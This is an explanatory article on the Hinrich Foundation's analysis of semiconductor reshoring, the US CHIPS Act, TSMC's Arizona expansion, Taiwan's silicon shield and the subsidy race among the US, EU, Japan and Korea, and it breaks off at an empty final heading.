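# The Hinrich Foundation on chip reshoring, the CHIPS Act and Taiwan

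## The foundation, the chip industry and the CHIPS Act

The Hinrich Foundation is a philanthropic organisation in Asia that publishes research on international trade and runs education programmes in the subject. Since 2020 its writers have followed efforts to move chip manufacturing out of East Asia, particularly the American policy of reshoring, which means bringing production back to the home country. They have written about the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, about other governments' subsidies, and about friend-shoring, which means moving production away from rivals and to allied countries. They disagree with one another on several of these matters.

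### The foundation and its authors

Merle A. Hinrich set up the Hinrich Foundation in 2012. According to the foundation's *Our story*, he worked to promote trade in Japan, Taiwan and Korea after 1966, and in 1970 he launched Asian Sources, a Hong Kong media group that connected Asian manufacturers with Western buyers. The foundation describes itself as an endowed not-for-profit body and lists "opposing protectionism and the weaponization of trade" among its aims. It operates through a 501(c)(3) corporation (a tax-exempt charity) in the United States and a company in Singapore, and says it accepts no external funding.

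So no chipmaker or government sponsors the research, which matters because industry associations supply many of the field's statistics. This does not make the foundation neutral, since its mission commits it to open trade. But a standing notice in its publications makes all facts and opinions "the sole responsibility of the author(s)", and the foundation does publish conflicting views. In three weeks of August and September 2022, it published a sceptical article on the CHIPS Act, a defence of it, and a mixed verdict.

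Alex Capri, a research fellow, has written most of the foundation's work on chips. He led the Asia-Pacific trade and customs practice of the accounting firm KPMG from 2007 to 2012, and the Hinrich Foundation's *Alex Capri* profile lists him as a lecturer at the National University of Singapore. Keith Rockwell, a senior research fellow, was a director at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a spokesman there for more than 25 years before retiring in June 2022. He writes about the trading system as a whole. In AFPC-USA's *Why the WTO Is Struggling to Adapt*, a podcast about his 2026 white paper, he argued that the WTO had reached an existential turning point. Halit Harput is an outside contributor. The Hinrich Foundation's *Halit Harput* profile describes him as a former Turkish trade ministry official who reports on policy changes for Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project based in Switzerland.

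The foundation's first text on chips was a primer, *Semiconductors at the heart of the US-China tech war* (Capri, 2020), published on 17 January 2020. It introduced techno-nationalism, the idea that runs through all of Capri's later work. He uses the term for a new strain of mercantilism that ties a nation's security, prosperity and social stability to its technological strength, and so justifies government intervention in markets. Two sequels followed in June 2021. *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* (Capri, 2021) examined whether chip manufacturing could return to America, and the other covered China's efforts to catch up. *Power in a small package* (Mark, 2021), published on 7 September 2021, discussed Taiwan's place in the supply chain. Jeremy Mark, a former Taipei bureau chief of the *Asian Wall Street Journal*, thought that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips gave the island some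 protection for the time being, a claim often called the silicon shield.

The CHIPS Act prompted several articles. On 16 August, a week after the signing, Capri warned in an article for the Hinrich Foundation (2022) that the law ran against the economics of the industry. Clyde Prestowitz, who negotiated with Japan over semiconductors for the US government in the 1980s, replied on 30 August in the Hinrich Foundation's *CHIPS as usual* (2022) that the industry had always been "a child of industrial policy". Henry Storey, an analyst at a Melbourne risk consultancy, took a position between the two on 6 September in the Hinrich Foundation's *CHIPS Act* (2022). He expected some waste, but less than industrial policy had produced elsewhere. That November, Harput (2022) asked in *The Hidden Costs of Friend-shoring* which market failure friend-shoring was meant to fix. The Hinrich Foundation (2024)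 published an article on the international subsidy race on 26 March 2024.

Later publications focus more on data centres. Capri's book *Techno-Nationalism* (2024) draws largely on research that the Hinrich Foundation commissioned, according to the foundation's announcement of the book. The same year, he wrote a paper on the rivalry between Beijing and Washington over data centres, and in November the foundation published an article by Kieran Thompson on the energy and space that data centres need.

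### From design to packaging

Chips, also called semiconductors or integrated circuits, are small pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits. They are in everything from toasters to advanced weapons (Bown and Wang 2024). The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023) divides them into advanced logic chips, which do the computing in laptops, phones and graphics processors; memory chips; and legacy chips, a mixed group that includes sensors, radio chips and power-management chips.

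Engineers first design a chip's circuits with specialised software, producing a set of files. In fabrication, machines in a factory called a fab build the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, through repeated rounds of oxidation (growing an insulating film), lithography (projecting the pattern with light) and etching (cutting it into the surface). Capri counts more than 50 types of specialised equipment in the process, and some of it comes from a single supplier. The last stage is assembly, test and packaging, in which workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and mount each in a casing with electrical connections.

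The chip industry labels fabrication processes in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry in the same area, though the number long ago stopped measuring any part of the chip. The most advanced processes in production at a given time are called the leading edge. Older processes, called the trailing edge, still produce large volumes of chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines.

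Early chip companies did all of this themselves. Packaging moved abroad first, because it needed a lot of labour and little secret knowledge. The American company Fairchild was assembling chips in Hong Kong in the 1960s, though Prestowitz dates the move to the mid-1980s, when American firms under pressure from Japanese rivals looked for savings and Singapore and Malaysia offered them land, loans and 20-year tax breaks. The United States never got this work back. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security Regarding Its Section 232* (2025) put the American share of packaging and testing capacity below 3% by revenue. In 2021, China had 134 of the world's 484 packaging and testing facilities, and North America had 65.

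The split between design and fabrication came from Taiwan. According to Prestowitz, the Taiwanese government wanted to stay ahead of China's economic development and approached Morris Chang, who had made chips at Texas Instruments. Chang proposed a foundry, a company that would make chips designed by others. With a great deal of government money, this became Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The East Asian Institute (2023) dates its founding to 1987 and calls it the pioneer of the "pure-play" foundry, which does no design. This attracted customers partly because they could hand over their designs without helping a competitor.

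The cost of fabs also encouraged companies to leave manufacturing to foundries. Prestowitz recalls that Intel executives once told Chinese officials a new fab cost about $6 billion; TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 at $12 billion. A fab that expensive earns its money back only if it runs close to full. Few companies sell enough of their own chips to keep a leading-edge fab busy, but a foundry can fill one with orders from many customers. American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm therefore invested in design and owned no fabs. Storey calls this arrangement, which lasted for decades, "a virtuous division of labour". Under this arrangement, the US share of world manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021.

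Capri and Prestowitz read this history differently. Capri's 2022 article presents chip supply chains as an example of how companies organise around efficiency when governments leave them alone. Prestowitz sees government involvement throughout, from the Pentagon's early purchases to Taiwan's capital for TSMC. Prestowitz is more convincing on origins, because private investors did not build the first large foundry unaided. But a subsidy in 1987 does not explain why customers kept coming for nearly forty years, and Capri's account of specialisation explains that better. The difference matters for reshoring because if governments created the pattern, another government might hope to change it.

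### How large Taiwan's share is

Figures for Taiwan's share of the industry range from 7% to 92%, depending on the measure. Capri's 2021 report gives Taiwan 63% of foundry revenue in 2020. Foundry revenue covers only contract manufacturing, so it leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself and nearly all memory chips, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce in their own fabs. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, includes these chips and puts Taiwan at less than a fifth of world capacity. It puts Taiwan at more than two thirds of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres.

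| Measure | Year | Taiwan | South Korea | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue (Capri) | 2020 | 63% | 18% | 6% | part of the remaining 13% |
| All chip-making capacity (Semiconductor Industry Association) | 2022 | 18% | 17% | 24% | 10% |
| Logic capacity below 10 nanometres (Semiconductor Industry Association) | 2022 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Industry sales, by home country of the seller (Storey) | 2021 | 7% | – | 5% | 47% |

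The last row looks odd beside the others because sales statistics of this kind credit a chip to the company that sells it under its own name. A processor that TSMC makes for Nvidia therefore counts as American. This is a poor measure of who could stop the supply, though it is a fair measure of who earns the money.

Some of these figures have since changed. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC alone at about 70% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and the United States, which had no capacity below 10 nanometres, now has some in Arizona. The 10-nanometre threshold understated Taiwan's lead even in 2022, when TSMC and Samsung were both starting production at 3 nanometres; Taiwan's share of the newest processes is higher than 69%. The often-repeated 92% is an older estimate of Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2019. Writers often confuse these measures. *Failures,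 Successes, and Challenges in Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing*, for example, credits Taiwan with over 60% of all the world's semiconductors, which is roughly its share of foundry revenue, and attributes the 92% to TSMC.

AI processors are leading-edge chips. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones and depends on TSMC to make them, as Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* describes. Most of that production is in Taiwan. Packaging matters more for AI processors than for ordinary chips because they need fast memory mounted right beside them. For years, TSMC did nearly all of this packaging in Taiwan too. A wafer made in Arizona may therefore still have to go to Taiwan for packaging before its chips can be used.

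The foundation's writing on chips does not single out AI. Capri's 2021 report mentions it alongside the internet of things, financial technology and quantum computing, and gives more space to the chip shortage then delaying car production. His 2022 article lists cars, smartphones, nuclear submarines and aerospace as uses for chips, but not AI. The March 2024 article on subsidies mentions AI briefly and is mostly about electric vehicles and batteries. The foundation's assessments of the cost of a chip shortage are therefore about carmakers and phone companies, which buy many trailing-edge chips. Taiwan does not dominate the supply of these as it does that of leading-edge chips.

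### The CHIPS Act and its guardrails

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022. The National Governors Association's *CHIPS and Science Act* page puts its total at $280 billion, but most of that is for general scientific research. The chip money is $52.7 billion, which the Carnegie Endowment (2022) breaks down into $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, $11 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for other purposes.

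*Chip Security* (Kim, 2025) presents the CHIPS Act as a national security measure to bring production home and reduce dependence on chips made in China. The foundation's 2024 subsidy article describes the law's purpose as reducing American exposure to Taiwan in case of a crisis there. The United States depends on China mainly for trailing-edge chips and packaging, and on Taiwan mainly for leading-edge chips, so a fab that reduces one dependence may do nothing for the other.

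The Commerce Department hands out the $39 billion as grants, loans and other support, and negotiates the amount and conditions with each applicant. The investment tax credit requires no negotiation. A company that builds or equips a qualifying chip plant in the United States subtracts a percentage of the cost from its tax bill, or receives the sum in cash if it owes too little tax. Congress set the rate at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in the tax law of July 2025, for plants and equipment that enter service after 2025. On a project with $20 billion of qualifying costs, the increase raises the credit from $5 billion to $7 billion. Under the 2022 text, construction has to begin by the end of 2026.

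The tax credits come on top of the $52 billion, although Capri's 2022 article counts them within it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity estimated them at $24 billion, based on the old rate. The credit has no cap, so its total cost depends on how much companies build. For a very large project, the credit can exceed the grant.

Both kinds of support come with guardrails, which restrict what a recipient may do in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the "countries of concern". For ten years after an award, the recipient may not materially expand its chip manufacturing capacity in any of them. The Commerce Department's rule of September 2023 defines a material expansion as new factory space or production lines that raise a plant's capacity by more than 5%. The limit is 10% for existing plants that make legacy chips (for logic, 28 nanometres and older). A company may exceed that limit, or build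 a new legacy plant, if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the same country. A second condition bars joint research and technology licensing with certain Chinese and other foreign entities if the technology raises national security concerns. The department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks either condition. Companies that take only the tax credit face a similar ten-year limit on expansion and can lose the full credit if they break it.

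Capri expected the law to seriously damage what he calls the "in-China-for-China" strategy, under which foreign chipmakers sell older technology to Chinese manufacturers and keep their best processes at home. He also predicted that companies that took the money would find it harder to resist Washington's China policy and might face reprisals from Beijing. The final rule was less harmful to the strategy than he feared. Its 85% exception permits something very close to it, so a subsidised company can go on making legacy chips in China for Chinese customers. In his article, the greater threat to that business is export controls, which apply whether or not a company has taken a subsidy. Washington had just tightened its licensing threshold from 10 to 14 nanometres and was considering 28. Prestowitz thought the worry misplaced, arguing that the Chinese government was set on self-sufficiency and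 that foreign chipmakers would lose their business there whatever the United States did.

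## Can leading-edge chip making move from Taiwan to the United States?

In June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law, Capri considered whether subsidies could bring leading-edge chip production from Taiwan to the United States. He expected some production to return, but slowly and at a high price.

### Capri's argument

Capri starts from the danger of relying on one place, calling single-source supply chains "fragile and highly vulnerable". A companion report from the same month, *China's microchip ambitions* (Capri, 2021), lists tension with Beijing, the pandemic and a long drought as threats to Taiwan's chip supply. In May 2021, stay-at-home orders in Taiwan pushed up electricity demand and caused blackouts, while the drought threatened an industry that uses a great deal of water. Capri thinks a stoppage in Taiwan could be as disruptive as the 2011 Fukushima earthquake,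 which shut down chip and car supply chains for months.

Capri also argues that geopolitics now matters more than markets in deciding where fabs go, and he compares the period to the space race. TSMC announced its Arizona fab in May 2020 after months of diplomatic pressure from Washington, although Taiwan was cheaper. By March 2021, Samsung and Intel had plans for American fabs worth $17 billion and $20 billion.

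But he saw large obstacles. Citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, he said that building and running a fab cost at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Skilled engineers were scarce. To make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona, TSMC would have to move many engineers from its research centres in Taiwan, and he doubted this would happen easily because the company mattered so much to the island's security. He estimated that $50 billion of public money over five years would raise the American share of world capacity from 12% to only about 15%.

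Capri was ambivalent about reshoring. In 2021 he advised against counting the United States out, because its financial, academic and technological resources were "compelling". Fourteen months later, in the Hinrich Foundation's *CHIPS on the table* (2022), he wrote that forcing these supply chains home "might fail, or at best produce the Galapagos syndrome". The phrase refers to Japanese mobile phones of the 2000s, which were more advanced than foreign phones but suited only Japanese networks and services. Like species that evolve on a remote island, they were so specialized that they sold almost nowhere else. The danger in chipmaking would be an American industry that sells only at home. Its fabs would then run below capacity, and it would need still more protection.

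The two positions are compatible. In 2021 he mostly asked whether the United States could rebuild its manufacturing, and in 2022 whether doing so made economic sense, at least in the near and medium term. But he doesn't say in either text how much extra cost greater security would justify, so both supporters and opponents of the CHIPS Act could quote him.

His point about single sources is somewhat weaker when the company that moves is TSMC. A TSMC fab in Arizona is a second location, but the supplier is the same and its processes come from research centres in Taiwan. During a blockade, the fab could keep running for a while, but it would lose access to new processes, visiting engineers and most of its packaging. Phoenix, a desert city, also has no obvious advantage over Taiwan in water supply.

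### How much of the cost gap public money covers

Subsidies can narrow a 30% cost gap without closing it. Suppose, in round numbers, that a fab costs 100 over its life in Taiwan and 130 in the United States, and that 50 of the 130 is for buildings and machines. TSMC's CHIPS Act grant was $6.6 billion on a planned investment of $65 billion, or about 10%, so a grant at the same rate would cover 5. The investment tax credit would cover another 12.5 at its original rate of 25%, leaving the company to pay 12.5 more than in Taiwan. At the present rate of 35%, the gap would shrink to 7.5.

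| | 10% grant, 25% credit | 10% grant, 35% credit | 2.5% grant, 35% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost in the United States | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grant | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Tax credit | 12.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Remaining gap | 12.5 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

The last column uses TSMC's increased pledge, which is now $265 billion. If TSMC's grant stays at $6.6 billion, it covers only 2.5% of that capital.

These results depend heavily on how much of the cost is capital, because the grant and the credit are both percentages of the capital cost. If capital made up 67 of the 130, a 10% grant and a 35% credit would close the gap. Capital may well make up more than 50 of the 130, because leading-edge fabs spend so much on machines.

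The 30% figure comes from an industry association that was lobbying for subsidies. The association's 2020 study with Boston Consulting Group attributed 40 to 70% of the gap to foreign government incentives. By that estimate, other countries' subsidies account for 12 to 21 of the 30 points, and only the remaining 9 to 18 reflect higher American costs, such as labour and construction. This weakens the case that reshoring is inefficient, because an American subsidy that matches a Taiwanese one costs taxpayers money but wastes less than the full gap suggests.

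### Morris Chang's objection

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, thought the gap was wider. In April 2022, he said on a Brookings Institution podcast that TSMC had been making chips in Camas, Washington, for 25 years at about 50% above its Taiwanese costs. In the illustration, an extra cost of 50 would leave 27.5 uncovered even with a 10% grant and the 35% credit. Chang called the American effort to expand manufacturing an expensive "exercise in futility". Capri had reported in 2021 that Chang also thought the United States lacked a manufacturing base and enough skilled workers, and that its engineers and managers had a different work ethic and style.

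Chang and Capri agree that American production costs more, but they judge it by different standards. Chang asked whether the chips could compete on world markets. A government that wants insurance against losing Taiwan can accept chips that cannot. Chang's answer was that in a war over Taiwan, the United States would have a lot more than chips to worry about. He was probably right about a full-scale war, but the insurance would be worth more in a lesser crisis, such as an earthquake or a partial blockade, when the American economy was short of chips but otherwise working.

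### TSMC's record in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has done better than its reputation for delay suggests. In 2020, TSMC planned to start production there in 2024, on a 5-nanometre process. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Volume production began in late 2024 on the newer 4-nanometre process, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends heavily on the skill of the people running the fab. The comparable yields are therefore good evidence that American workers can do the job, although TSMC needed Taiwanese staff to get there.

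The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* gives the second fab's original completion date as 2026, but TSMC later delayed production until 2027 or 2028. At its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC moved the start of production up to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. The dates below for the third and fourth fabs come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles as fabs and packaging ramp*.

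| Arizona fab | Process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Building complete, equipment going in, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres or newer | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nanometres or newer | Early site work under way |
| Fifth | 2 nanometres or newer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |

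TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025. Arizona will start on 3 nanometres nearly five years after Taiwan, and strictly speaking nothing TSMC makes there today is at the leading edge. Intel makes chips with a leading-edge process, 18A, at Chandler, near Phoenix, but it developed that process in the United States, so the production did not move from Taiwan. The lag matters less for AI because Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a 4-nanometre process. Packaging those processors is a bigger problem. TSMC broke ground on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and aims to have it working by 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

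Evidence on cost is less complete than evidence on dates. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost her company 5% to 20% more than chips from Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona, because machines account for most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere. If the true gap is 20% or less, a 10% grant and the 35% credit more than cover it, since together they return 22.5 in the illustration.

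TSMC's accounts make Arizona look worse. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. These are averages for the whole company, and the new fabs make only a small part of its output, so the extra cost per chip must be far higher. If, again for illustration, they brought in a tenth of revenue at the same prices, a loss of 2.5 points would mean that their production costs were more than 80% above Taiwan's. Some of the extra cost is temporary, because a new fab bears the full depreciation of its machines before it has enough orders to keep them busy. But TSMC expects the effect on its margin to grow as it expands abroad.

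TSMC can afford its overseas losses. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter after those losses, compared with just under 60% for 2022. Chen adds that the first Arizona fab is now contributing to profits. These results make it hard to call the move futile, at least while demand for AI processors stays so strong.

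AI demand also complicates Capri's claim that geopolitics outranks markets. The $12 billion project of 2020 had become a $165 billion plan by March 2025, and TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) attributes the growth both to AI and to governments' worries about relying on Taiwan. President Trump credits his tariffs, although construction began under Biden and CHIPS Act money helped pay for it. The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that Trump put the total at $365 billion at the groundbreaking, while the company confirmed that it was still $265 billion. TSMC is now considering sites in Texas too, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others. Demand explains why TSMC is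 building so many fabs, but not why it puts some of them where costs are higher. Capri's explanation still works for that, since tariff threats and tax credits both come from Washington.

The fifth groundbreaking came less than four weeks before the deadline to start building plants that qualify for the tax credit. Fabs that TSMC begins later may not qualify unless Congress extends the credit. In the illustration, the gap for a fab without the credit is at least 25.

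So far there is no sign of the Galapagos syndrome. The Arizona fabs use the same processes as those in Taiwan and serve Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, which sell worldwide. A foundry is well placed to avoid the problem because it copies a process that already has customers. The warning could still come true in a milder form if demand fell and TSMC's customers chose to buy their chips from the cheaper fabs in Taiwan.

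### How large the American share could become

Capri's forecast of 15% looks about right, but it covers total capacity, which is the wrong measure for leading-edge chip making. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2024 report projected that the American share of world capacity would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% by 2032, but would have fallen to 8% without the CHIPS Act. By that estimate the law adds six points, twice the gain that Capri expected. Total capacity counts a wafer of older power chips the same as a wafer of AI processors, and China is adding trailing-edge fabs so quickly that other countries' shares hardly move. For logic chips below 10 nanometres, the same report projected that the American share would rise from zero to 28%.

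That projection predates $200 billion of TSMC's pledges. The City of Phoenix says that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once it has built all its announced fabs. TSMC gave the same figure in April 2025, when the plan was $100 billion smaller. Either the city repeated an old figure or TSMC expects its Taiwanese capacity to grow just as fast. The second is plausible, since 张 reports that the company will build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Leading-edge chip making is therefore spreading to the United States, but most of it is staying in Taiwan.

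### The silicon shield

Even a partial move could affect Taiwan's security. Believers in the silicon shield argue that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because China would not risk losing its chips in a war and the United States needs them enough to defend it.

Capri called this a myth in June 2021. He noted that tension across the strait had risen more since early 2020 than in decades, and that President Xi Jinping might want unification as his legacy, possibly timed to the Chinese army's centenary in 2027. He also cited the pandemic and the drought. Only the point about Xi bears on deterrence, because a leader who wants unification badly enough will accept the economic damage. Blackouts and droughts only give customers a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Mark, writing for the foundation three months later, was less dismissive.

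Capri's own material supports a better argument, which is that the fear of losing Taiwanese chips can restrain China only if China can buy them. In 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, because of new American rules, and it later suspended orders from seven Chinese supercomputing organisations. Each such restriction leaves Beijing with less to lose. China still had plenty to lose when Capri wrote, having imported close to $380 billion of semiconductor technology in 2020. But the deterrent was already weakest for the most advanced chips, where Taiwan's lead is greatest.

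The other half of the shield depends on Washington. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and two veterans of Taiwan's chip industry, Burn Lin and Chintay Shih, argue that the CHIPS Act weakens both TSMC and Taiwan. TSMC's results so far don't support the claim about the company. It has record margins, and its revenue is on course to grow by about 44% in 2026, although the AI boom could be masking the harm from spreading its engineers across two continents. The claim about Taiwan is harder to dismiss, because a United States that can make its own leading-edge chips has one less reason to defend the island.

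Others expect the fabs to bring the two countries closer. Huynh (2022), an international relations lecturer in Vietnam, argued that chip dependencies between Taiwan and like-minded countries would increase the need to support the island in a crisis. The Stimson Center expects factories abroad to consolidate Taiwan's economic and security ties with the United States. But it also points out that the American rationale for onshoring would be much weaker if TSMC kept its most advanced processes in Taiwan. This leaves Taiwan in an awkward position, because Washington is paying to reduce the dependence that gives it a reason to protect the island.

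The reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the 2030s. Arizona still relies on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and packaging, so its fabs give American companies a larger stake in the island's safety. The packaging plant will remove part of that reliance by 2029 if it opens on time. CSET's *Taiwan's Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026) summarises a January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article on how TSMC's growth abroad was challenging the idea that chips alone could shield Taiwan.

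The AI boom has made the world more dependent on Taiwan. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors in EU-Taiwan Relations* (2026) calls Taiwan the indispensable manufacturing hub for AI infrastructure and puts its 2025 economic growth above 8%. TSMC still makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026). Even if Arizona reaches 30% of TSMC's newest capacity, a war would cut off access to most of the rest. The United States would still have a strong economic reason to prevent a war, though a decision to send American forces would depend on much besides chips.

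## The subsidy race between the US, Europe, Japan and Korea

The US and other governments subsidize chip factories. A subsidy race begins when governments raise their subsidies in response to one another to win or keep the same industry. The usual objection is that they all pay more and end up with roughly the factories they would have had anyway.

### The logic of a race

An invented example shows how this can happen. A company will build a fab in one of two countries, and the fab is worth 10 to its host. If neither government pays, each has an even chance of getting the fab and expects to gain 5. If only one government pays 3, it wins the fab and gains 7 after the subsidy, while the other gets nothing. If both offer 3, each has an even chance of gaining 7 and expects 3.5.

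Each government does better by paying, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the other doesn't pay, and 3.5 instead of nothing if the other does. So both pay, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The company gets the 3 that they lose between them. The bidding wouldn't stop at 3 either, because a government that raised its offer to 3.1 would win and keep 6.9. In principle the offers could climb until the winner paid nearly 10.

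This result depends on the company building only one fab. Suppose instead that it builds a fab in each country that pays, or one fab if neither does. Suppose also that each fab is worth 2 to the other country, through cheaper chips or a second source in a crisis.

| | One fab in total | Subsidies add a second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 5 each | 6 each |
| Only one pays | 7 for the payer, 0 for the other | 7 for the payer, 2 for the other |
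| Both pay | 3.5 each | 9 each |

Both governments now gain from the race if there is enough demand for two fabs. If a glut cut each fab's value to its host below 4 and nothing else changed, both would again be better off if neither paid.

Demand is strong at the moment. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that world chip sales will grow by 90% in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, mainly because of AI. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany at the same time. But a fab takes years to build and runs for decades, so a good year for sales does not rule out a later glut.

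### Thompson's "tit-for-tat" diagnosis

In *Fighting subsidies with subsidies*, published by the Hinrich Foundation in March 2024, Kieran Thompson described "almost a tit-for-tat subsidy race" and saw no sign of it slowing. In Thompson's account, decades of Chinese subsidies provoked the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate law with large tax credits for electric cars and batteries. These laws then forced America's allies to respond. The European Commission relaxed its limits on state aid so that member governments could match foreign offers for strategic projects. Japan and Korea let their companies collect American subsidies while paying them to keep building at home.

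The diagnosis fits batteries better than chips. Most of his examples of retaliation concern the Inflation Reduction Act, and both of the Japanese grants he lists went to battery plants. For chips, Japan and Korea announced large programmes in 2021, and the European Commission proposed its own Chips Act in February 2022, six months before Biden signed the American one. The allies may have been anticipating American subsidies, which Washington had debated since 2020, but the worldwide chip shortage explains the timing at least as well.

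Thompson also reports an IMF estimate that when China introduces a subsidy, the EU is 90% likely to respond with a trade restriction within 12 months. He gives no source. The nearest match is *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, a January 2024 working paper by IMF economists and Simon Evenett, the founder of Global Trade Alert. The paper found that governments were more likely to intervene in sectors where other governments had already done so. This correlation across the whole economy does not establish the 90% figure for chips. The figure also concerns trade restrictions, so it is little evidence of a subsidy race. And because China subsidises so many products and the EU restricts so many, an EU restriction would often follow a Chinese subsidy within a year by coincidence.

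### How much of the money is public

Nearly all of the money in Korea's plan, which Thompson describes as a "US$477 billion public-private investment" and which is nominally nine times as large as the CHIPS Act, is private. The Korean government announced 622 trillion won of investment by 2047, with 500 trillion from Samsung and 122 trillion from SK Hynix. Its own support package, which it enlarged in April 2025, is worth 33 trillion won (about $23 billion), including 20 trillion in low-interest loans. Korea also gives large chipmakers a tax credit, now 20%. Even if the credit lasted until 2047 and covered the whole plan, it would cost the treasury about 124 trillion won, and the companies would still bear most of the cost.

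| Programme | Headline figure | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | $52.7 billion | All of it, plus the tax credit |
| European Union, 2023 | €86 billion by 2030 | About 5% from the EU budget; national governments and companies supply the rest |
| Japan, 2024 | More than 50 trillion yen over ten years | More than 10 trillion yen by fiscal 2030, partly as loans and guarantees |
| Korea, 2024 | 622 trillion won by 2047 | Tax credits, and a separate package of 33 trillion won |

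Korean companies have since raised their investment plans by far more than the subsidies could explain. In November 2025, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said the Yongin site alone could need about 600 trillion won, because AI processors use so many of the company's memory chips.

Public money makes up a larger share of the total in Japan. The government promised up to 476 billion yen for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, about 40% of the cost, and production began there at the end of 2024. It has also committed more than 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, a start-up that plans to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027. Rapidus's eight founding shareholders, including Toyota and Sony, invested only 7.3 billion yen. Private investors would surely have offered more if they had thought the project was likely to be profitable.

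In Germany, public money covers about half of the €10 billion cost of a TSMC joint venture in Dresden. In Arizona, TSMC's original grant and tax credit came to about a third of qualifying costs. Germany, the US and Japan each paid TSMC between about a third and a half of its costs, as one would expect if they were bidding against each other. But the Kumamoto and Dresden fabs both use trailing-edge processes, and TSMC did not have to choose one country over another.

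The EU's programme has the widest gap between ambition and funding. Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors* gives the estimated investment as €86 billion. All About Industries' *European Court of Auditors criticizes* puts the total at $91 billion, with only about $4.8 billion of that from the EU budget. By June 2026 the EU Chips Act had helped to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment, according to AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Act aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) calls that "highly unlikely" and notes that the outcome depends largely on member states and private investors. EUbusiness reports that the Commission itself forecasts a share of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022.

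Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg was the largest project. Germany promised €9.9 billion, a third of the cost. Intel postponed the fab in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland, because it was losing money and lacked customers for the capacity. Thompson had presented Magdeburg as a result of Europe's new freedom to subsidise. His other German example was a battery plant by the Swedish company Northvolt, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Germany had outbid its rivals for both companies, but neither could afford to build. Germany kept the Magdeburg money because Intel would have received it only as it built.

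The European Commission proposed a successor law, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. European Parliament Research describes the first law's results as "mixed" and says it concentrated too much on very large fabs and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand. The new proposal therefore tries to create customers for European chips as well as build factories. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) reports a goal of €120 billion in investment by 2035, including a €30 billion foundry for AI chips at 3 nanometres. The source of the money is undecided because, as Science|Business notes, the proposal coincides with negotiations over the EU's 2028–34 budget.

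### Do the subsidies ever end?

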